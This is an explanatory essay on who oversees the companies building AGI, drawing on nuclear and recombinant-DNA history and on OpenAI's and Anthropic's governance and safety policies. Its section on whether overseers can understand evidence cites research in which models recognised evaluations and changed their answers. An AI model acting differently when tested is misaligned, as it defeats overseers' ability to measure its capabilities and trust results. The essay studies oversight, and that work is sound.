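# Who should oversee the companies building AGI, and whether oversight can act before the technology spreads

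## Who leads AGI development, and what overseeing them means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. A handful of companies are trying to build one, and as of December 2026 three are ahead: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These leading labs build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. No public body appointed them, which leaves open who should oversee them, how much the overseers should see, and whether anyone could act before other developers have the same capabilities.

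### How the leading labs came to lead

Which of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leads depends on the month and the test. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among 74 models, with 65 points, on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's newest model came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance.

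Computing power ("compute") and the money to pay for it separate these companies from most would-be rivals. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor. Google DeepMind used 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, with Meta's lab and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI behind them. The error ranges are wide, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's overlap a good deal. The growth is clearer, with OpenAI's compute rising about seventeenfold in two years.

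When Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI remains private, and Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that it will therefore lose its place among the leaders, because cash buys model quality. This is one commentator's forecast based on funding, and OpenAI's models had not fallen behind when Pejic made it.

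The companies grew out of rivalry. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit, whereas the original belonged to a government. The email became public through a lawsuit between the two men and appears in both *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

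OpenAI launched that December. According to OpenAI (2024), a post the company wrote to rebut Musk, its founders had decided by 2017 that they needed billions of dollars for compute, and in 2019 they created a for-profit company within the nonprofit. In an email included in the post, co-founder Greg Brockman outlined a path from a nonprofit through 2017 to a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, later left with six others, CBS News reported. He now runs Anthropic. Musk started his own competitor in 2023.

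The leading labs selected themselves. Their founders judged that AGI was coming whatever they did and would go better in their hands than in someone else's, and they found investors to fund the work. Anthropic still reasons this way. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes building a technology the company thinks may be dangerous as "a calculated bet" on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. That premise may well be true, and it becomes more likely each time someone acts on it, because every new entrant gives the others another reason to think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. The companies did not need anyone outside them to accept the premise before they began.

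Asked on television who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that power in the industry concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Even if the speed was accidental, the ambition was deliberate. In July 2017, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

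The companies leading AGI development chose that role themselves, as is normal in business. But a company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States, such as a heart monitor, first needs a regulator's permission. The AI labs took the lead without needing any similar permission.

### Monitoring, oversight and accountability

Monitoring means observing what a developer and its models do. Oversight means monitoring with some power to demand changes or to delay or stop a release. A body can easily monitor developers without having that power. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ministers created in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before their release, but only when companies choose to give it access. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute cannot make a company hand over a model, change one or withhold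 one.

Rost compares six ways of governing AI and borrows a test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. The test has three requirements, and monitoring meets only the first: someone must be able to observe the actor's conduct, require the actor to justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification fails.

The other distinction concerns who holds the power. Under self-governance, a company or group of companies sets and enforces its own rules, while external accountability means answering to an outside party that can impose consequences. Rost finds that the labs' voluntary commitments meet none of Bovens's conditions, because the labs write the commitments, define the risks and judge their own compliance. This problem is structural, since even a company that governs itself conscientiously for years remains free to change the rules when they become expensive.

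Some oversight bodies are only partly independent of the company they oversee. Meta created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. Meta chose many of the first members and still supplies all the funding. One of those first members defends the board as a working model in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but wants future AI overseers to have members the company did not pick, binding decisions, and a mandate to act before harm occurs.

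### The stages at which an overseer could act

During training, a new model exists only on its developer's chips. Halting the training delays the developer and costs it money, but takes nothing away from anyone else. Few companies own the hardware used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government with authority over those five could in principle reach most large training runs. It could not so easily reach Chinese companies, which owned just over 5% by Epoch AI's estimate.

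The developer next deploys the model internally, using it for the company's own code and research, often before any public release. Outsiders may not know the model exists. An overseer with access could still have it switched off, but by then the developer's staff rely on it and it is already acting on real systems.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or partners, so it knows who they are and can cut them off. In a public release, it no longer chooses who uses the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can still change or withdraw it, though doing so breaks whatever its customers have built on it. If it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

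The last stage begins when other developers have matched the model. An order to the first company then leaves the others with the same capability, so an overseer has to reach every developer that has it, some of them in other countries.

Control weakens along this path because each step adds parties an overseer would have to reach and people who would lose something if it acted. The steps do not always happen in order, since a thief who copies a model during internal deployment can take it straight to the last stage. Developers also train the next model while selling the current one, so an overseer may face several stages at once. The stage a rule covers therefore matters. Before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. As he described it, the rule covered release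 but not training or internal use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people rarely act early to control a technology, even though control may be strongest then. At that stage nobody knows enough about the technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

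The dilemma has exceptions. Civilian nuclear power and aviation went on to build good safety records, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of managing such risks, even though Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly. The article argues that knowledge was poor in both industries but control was unusually good, because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and nearly everyone agreed that the dangers needed controlling. It also lists risks that arise from research itself, before anyone deploys a technology, among the easier ones to manage, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest.

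Frontier AI arguably belongs in both groups at different times. During training it looks a little like nuclear power, with a few very large sites and a few expert operators. After public release it is about as clear an example of the hard cases as any.

Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Having many small AI developers would make society less dependent on any one company, but they would be much harder to oversee than three large ones.

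The second half of the dilemma, in which control becomes slow and costly, combines two processes that affect oversight differently. The first is spread, in which a capability reaches other developers or the general public through rival models, open weights, copying or theft. An overseer can then no longer contain the capability by acting on one company. The second is adoption, in which people and organisations put the technology to use. Adoption can be much slower than spread, and it creates users and businesses with a stake in keeping the technology as it is.

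Users can come to depend heavily on one company's product before any rival has caught up with it. OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI, and Pejic puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%. A capability can also become available from several developers years before most organisations do much with it. Slow adoption gives governments time to write rules for hospitals or banks, but much less time to prevent deliberate misuse, which takes only one attacker with the model. The time available to prevent misuse depends on the lead time, the interval between a capability first existing in one lab and others having it, which recent measurements put in months.

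### Whether an overseer can understand what it sees

All of this assumes that the overseer can understand the evidence. Rost calls this assumption "cognitive comparability" and thinks it weakens as models improve. American courts have used sentencing software whose workings were a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it, given access. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being smarter than the people who run the plant. Tests of a frontier model provide weaker evidence, because they can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and changed their answers accordingly.

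Rost cautions that the ratings are one analyst's. Rost also notes that the arrangements governing the most capable systems are the weakest by design, so the comparison cannot show whether the systems' capability or the arrangements' weakness is to blame.

An AI developer's staff know how they trained the model, which tests it failed and what it did when they used it themselves. An overseer with good access can learn much of this, but access will not help with what the developer itself does not understand about the model. This somewhat changes the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that regulators usually know too little early on, because some of the knowledge they lack about AI already exists inside the company.

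### Five questions for any overseer

Bodies that claim to oversee AI developers differ so much that their titles say little about the oversight they provide. They can be compared by asking who chose the overseer, what it can see, when it sees it, what it can publish and what it can stop. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the power to block a release is of little use to a body that first sees the model on release day, and full access achieves little if the developer can keep the findings secret.

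The table applies the questions to the British institute and to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its role as regulator of medical devices that use AI, as Rost describes them in early 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | FDA, for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Ministers, without legislation | Legislators, by statute |
| What can it see? | Models that companies agree to share | Evidence of safety and efficacy that makers must supply |
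| When? | Before release, if the company cooperates | Before sale; afterwards it depends largely on makers' own reports |
| What can it publish? | Evaluation reports, though no rule requires anyone to disclose that a company refused access | Summaries of its decisions and a database of adverse events |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Sales: it can order recalls and withdraw authorization |

The FDA does better in every row, and Rost rates its accountability the strongest among the AI regulators in the comparison. But most of the devices it has authorized are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. When Rost wrote, the FDA had not authorized any device built on generative AI.

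## Two earlier attempts to set controls before a technology spread: atomic energy and recombinant DNA

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked five men how the world might control atomic energy before other countries had them too. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Both groups tried to set controls while few people could build the bombs or do the experiments. The atomic plan failed and the biologists' pause held, though the biologists had an easier problem to solve.

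### Why inspection alone would fail

The five men were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report because the five worked for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. They started from the idea most people then had, a treaty banning atomic weapons and inspectors to enforce it. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

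Their main reason was that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A country could lawfully complete most of the steps toward a bomb by mining uranium, enriching it and running reactors that produce plutonium. Inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended to do with the material.

Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, in a field that was changing quickly, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The board doubted that good engineers would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it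 a reason to cheat first.

The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous stages: uranium and thorium mines, enrichment plants, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers and some kinds of power generation. Because the Authority would do its own research, it would attract capable people and keep up with the technology.

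Ownership by the Authority would also make inspection easier. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", whatever its owner said the ore was for. Inspectors would only have to find such a mine, which is much easier than showing that a lawful one is being misused. The board wanted the warning to come early enough for other countries to respond. It estimated that a country diverting fuel from one of the safer power reactors would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

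All this depended on uranium, the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions. The board admitted that control would have been far harder if people could have got atomic energy from clay or iron.

Some of the board's technical judgements were wrong. It thought that "denaturing" fissionable material, by mixing in a substance that made it unusable in bombs, would make it fairly safe to distribute. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is not technically possible. But the board had expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and wanted the Authority to keep updating it.

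### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for violators. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no great power could use its UN veto to protect violators. The reason given was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate in the Security Council.

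Critics in Washington, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, regardless of what the Council did. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

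Baruch gets much of the blame for this, but the original report deserves some of it. The board had also put control of raw materials first and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Under either version, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had atomic bombs.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones within three months, then organising controls, the reverse of Baruch's order. The United States would not disarm on those terms. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses documents from Stalin's files to show that Stalin followed the talks closely, but this does not mean he wanted a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was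 certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

The Soviet leadership also had reason to fear inspection. Foreign surveyors would learn where the mines and plants were, and some American generals openly favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The leadership expected the Authority, like the UN at the time, to be under American influence.

The American side was also offering less than it appeared to. Six weeks after Baruch spoke, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular reporting and inspection of national programmes, but the United States and its allies rejected the controls as inadequate. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, compares that proposal to the system most countries accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have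 covered the two superpowers. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, and it is hard to find a single change that would have saved the plan.

The Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council.

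### The Soviet test and the agency that followed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and three years and five months after the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The board had expected the American advantage to end in five to twenty years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was among the officials who thought it could last as long as twenty. The best forecast dated from September 1944, when the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

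Groves's error was partly about uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada tried to corner the market, and for several years they bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. American officials believed Soviet ore was too poor to be used quickly. Controlling a scarce material restrains only those who cannot find their own supply, and nobody in Washington knew how much uranium the Soviet Union had.

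International control came back in a weaker form. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect uranium and other nuclear material from the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful use. These donations would gradually shrink the powers' military stocks. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50. The pool of donated material never developed as planned, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957.

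The agency kept little of the 1946 design beyond an international staff with some right to inspect and the dual role of promoting and policing atomic energy. It did not own the mines or plants. Joining legally obliged a country only to pay its share of the costs, and a country had to accept inspection only if it took the agency's help or asked to be inspected. Breaches went to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The Soviet Union had also backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

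David Fischer, who worked at the agency from the start, recalled in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to be carried out soon. The agency had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

Barnard and colleagues had rejected roughly this arrangement, in which national programmes are subject to inspection. They were probably too pessimistic about it. Fischer estimated that by the 1990s 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple bomb, and that most had decided against it for political reasons, such as the protection of an ally. Inspection can reassure countries that already have a reason not to build a bomb, but it could not have stopped Stalin from building one.

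### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA, unlike the atomic bomb, had caused no disaster when scientists began to worry about it, and nobody knew whether the danger was real. By 1973 researchers in California could cut a gene out of one organism, join it to a small ring of bacterial DNA and let bacteria copy it. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that might have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

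In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

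The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. A small committee led by Berg invited about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. At the opening session the organisers excluded biological weapons and human genetic modification from the discussion, limiting it to whether and how the experiments could be done safely.

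The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and some thought the meeting unnecessary. On the third evening the lawyers explained that a laboratory could face ruinous lawsuits if its organisms made someone ill, which made participants take the matter more seriously. By the next day most of them had accepted a scheme that matched precautions to estimated risk. Low-risk work needed ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms, filtered air and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

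NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some work, including deliberate release into the environment. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for research they funded. Companies using their own money could ignore them. Genentech, the first firm built around the technique, had opened two months before the guidelines came out. Bills in Congress to cover private work failed, so industry's compliance stayed voluntary.

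### Was Asilomar a success?

Defenders of the recombinant DNA controls have a good case. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, before any accident and against their own short-term interest. Their pause lasted months, while a law would have taken years. The precautions were also adjustable, and NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the common experiments were safe. By the early 1980s most of the work was exempt. No outbreak has been traced to the research.

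The absence of an outbreak doesn't prove that the rules worked. If the original danger was small, as most biologists came to believe, there would have been no outbreak under weaker rules either. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause their research for a while, but its rules never had to contain a serious hazard.

The other objection is about who took part in the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, even though they were making public policy. Nobody represented the technicians who would handle the bacteria or the people who lived near the laboratories. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the organisers reduced a political question to the technical question of containment, which they were well placed to answer and which let the research continue.

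Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to such weapons, and no laboratory safety rule would have dealt with that.

### The city of Cambridge takes its own look

In the summer of 1976, Harvard University was planning a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why the city should rely on rules written by the people who wanted to do the research. The city council imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments, initially for three months, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

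The city manager appointed residents who did not work in the field, among them a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, who became chair. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as a community member on the committee overseeing each institution's work and tests of the bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The council made the recommendations law the following month. Unlike the guidelines, the ordinance applied to all such research in the city, regardless of who funded it.

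Many scientists had feared the board would lead to panic or a ban. Its members reached a conclusion close to Asilomar's, which suggests that laypeople can weigh a technical risk if they have time and access to experts who disagree. Unlike international bodies, the board also had the advantage of being able to keep a building closed while it deliberated.

### What gave each control its hold

| | Atomic Development Authority, as proposed | IAEA in 1957 | NIH under its 1976 guidelines | Cambridge review board |
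|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | UN members, by treaty | Governments, by treaty | The US government; scientists drafted most of the rules | The city manager, for an elected council |
| What could it see? | All dangerous work, as its owner, with access to survey for ore | Only what countries placed under its safeguards | Work described by researchers it funded | Plans and testimony from the universities |
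| When? | From the mine onwards | After a country sought its help | Before the riskier experiments began | Before Harvard's laboratory opened |
| What could it publish? | Left for the treaty to settle | Reports of breaches, to the UN | Its rules and decisions | A full public report |
| What could it stop? | Any dangerous work outside its control, if governments backed it | Little beyond suspending a member | Federal funding | Nothing itself; the council could ban work |

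Both attempts relied on something their advocates could control, not on a full understanding of the technology. For atomic energy, that was a scarce ore and a few enormous plants. Recombinant DNA research needed only common bacteria and enzymes that biologists could make or buy, so nobody could have rationed the ingredients. But few laboratories had the skills in 1974, most of their leaders knew one another, and a single agency funded much of the work in the United States. There was also little money to be made yet, so a laboratory that waited would lose some months and perhaps a discovery.

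Like atomic energy, frontier AI is concentrated at a small number of sites, at least during training, and advanced computing chips may be its scarce material. The paper *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) questions proposals for an IAEA for AI. It contrasts nuclear energy, which depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials, with AI weapons, which may be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide.

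AI differs most from atomic energy after a model has been trained. Barnard and colleagues divided the American monopoly into knowledge, which would spread regardless, and physical facilities, which a treaty could transfer on a schedule. A trained model fits neither category well. It takes a huge facility to produce, like plutonium, but anyone who obtains the file can copy it as easily as a formula. An authority that controlled every large data center could therefore detect the training of a new model and still have no control over copies of the previous one.

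The "red light" may be the most useful idea to carry over. A rule against unlicensed training above a certain scale would spare an overseer from judging the developer's intent, as the ban on private uranium mines would have done. It would also face the same political problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

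Frontier AI has no single funder like NIH, which could enforce its guidelines without a new law by threatening to withhold grants. The leading labs raise their money from investors and customers, as Genentech did, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep pushing the science forward whatever governments do. The companies that own most of the computing power come closest to NIH's position, since they could refuse to supply it. But several of them build frontier models themselves, and the others earn money by renting out the chips.

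## Companies overseeing themselves: boards, safety policies and joint pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic had no outside funder to restrain them as the NIH had restrained biologists, and they set up restraints of their own. Each gave some power over the company to people with no financial stake in it, and each published rules for handling dangerous models. OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days, and Anthropic gave up its best-known promise in 2026.

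### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

From 2019, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit company. Investors could earn a capped return but had no vote on who sat on the board, and OpenAI warned them that its mission came before their profits. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were off the board.

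The directors had legal control of OpenAI, and no court overruled them. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave in a weekend, and it ran on Microsoft's computers. The staff also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A mass resignation would probably have ended that sale.

OpenAI's board failed partly through poor execution. The directors never gave the staff a convincing explanation, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days. A better-prepared board might have held out. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) puts more weight on the company's structure and cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that any such arrangement can restrain the profit motive. Caputo writes that almost half of OpenAI's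 safety researchers left after the old board lost control.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board's first problem was a lack of reliable information. The board also never tried to stop a particular model, so nobody knows whether the staff would have accepted that more readily than losing Altman.

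Caputo found a similar weakness below board level. In 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a warning to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members and no rule protected them from removal, so the board depended for warnings on people chosen by the person it was supposed to oversee.

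Caputo would borrow protections from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve: board approval of appointments, limits on dismissal, and a budget that does not depend on the company's growth. These would slow OpenAI down, which Caputo accepts as a drawback of regulation. They would not replace government oversight.

### What two attorneys general kept in place

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company so that it could raise money more easily. Because the nonprofit is a charity registered in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of both states could object if its assets stopped serving its charitable purpose. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

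The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained conditions:

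- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

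The 2023 board had no such backing. Two elected officials now have an agreement they can try to enforce, so part of OpenAI's self-governance has become external accountability through charity law.

But when the restructuring closed, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee's independence depended heavily on its chair. The conditions also don't address the pressures that defeated the board in 2023, since employees still own shares, which have become far more valuable, and can still leave. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the company may already have used a model internally for months before releasing it.

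### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's version is a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, one of five at first, rising to a majority over several years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

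The Trust is further from daily decisions than OpenAI's old board was. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It picks some of the directors who can, and they have duties to shareholders as well as to the company's mission. This makes a sudden rupture like OpenAI's less likely, but the Trust would also be slow to deal with a single dangerous model.

The 2023 design also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, which is reasonable for an untested structure, but it also means that shareholders, whom the Trust is meant to restrain, can remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

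### The safety policy that promised a pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Anthropic would test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed the security and safeguards of the next level. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

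Anthropic also judged whether it was keeping to the policy. Its log of changes still lists the shortfalls it found in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting its own breaches, but it also decided how serious they were and rewrote the rule it had broken.

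A much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. Many of the demanding standards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

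The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most capable systems in the policy, those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For these, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. It is promising substantial effort, but it does not promise that the model will be safe enough, or that it will stop if the model isn't.

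Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

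The argument may be right about the risk, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people had made important decisions relying on promises that Anthropic broke.

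The rewrite commits Anthropic to less than before but lets outsiders see more of its reasoning. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks and covering some models it uses only internally. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself against them. It made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In April 2026 it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

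### How twelve companies' policies compare

Other developers had published similar policies by then, most of them after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions.

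Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

The gap was widest on governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, often without making clear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues also found several companies measuring their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

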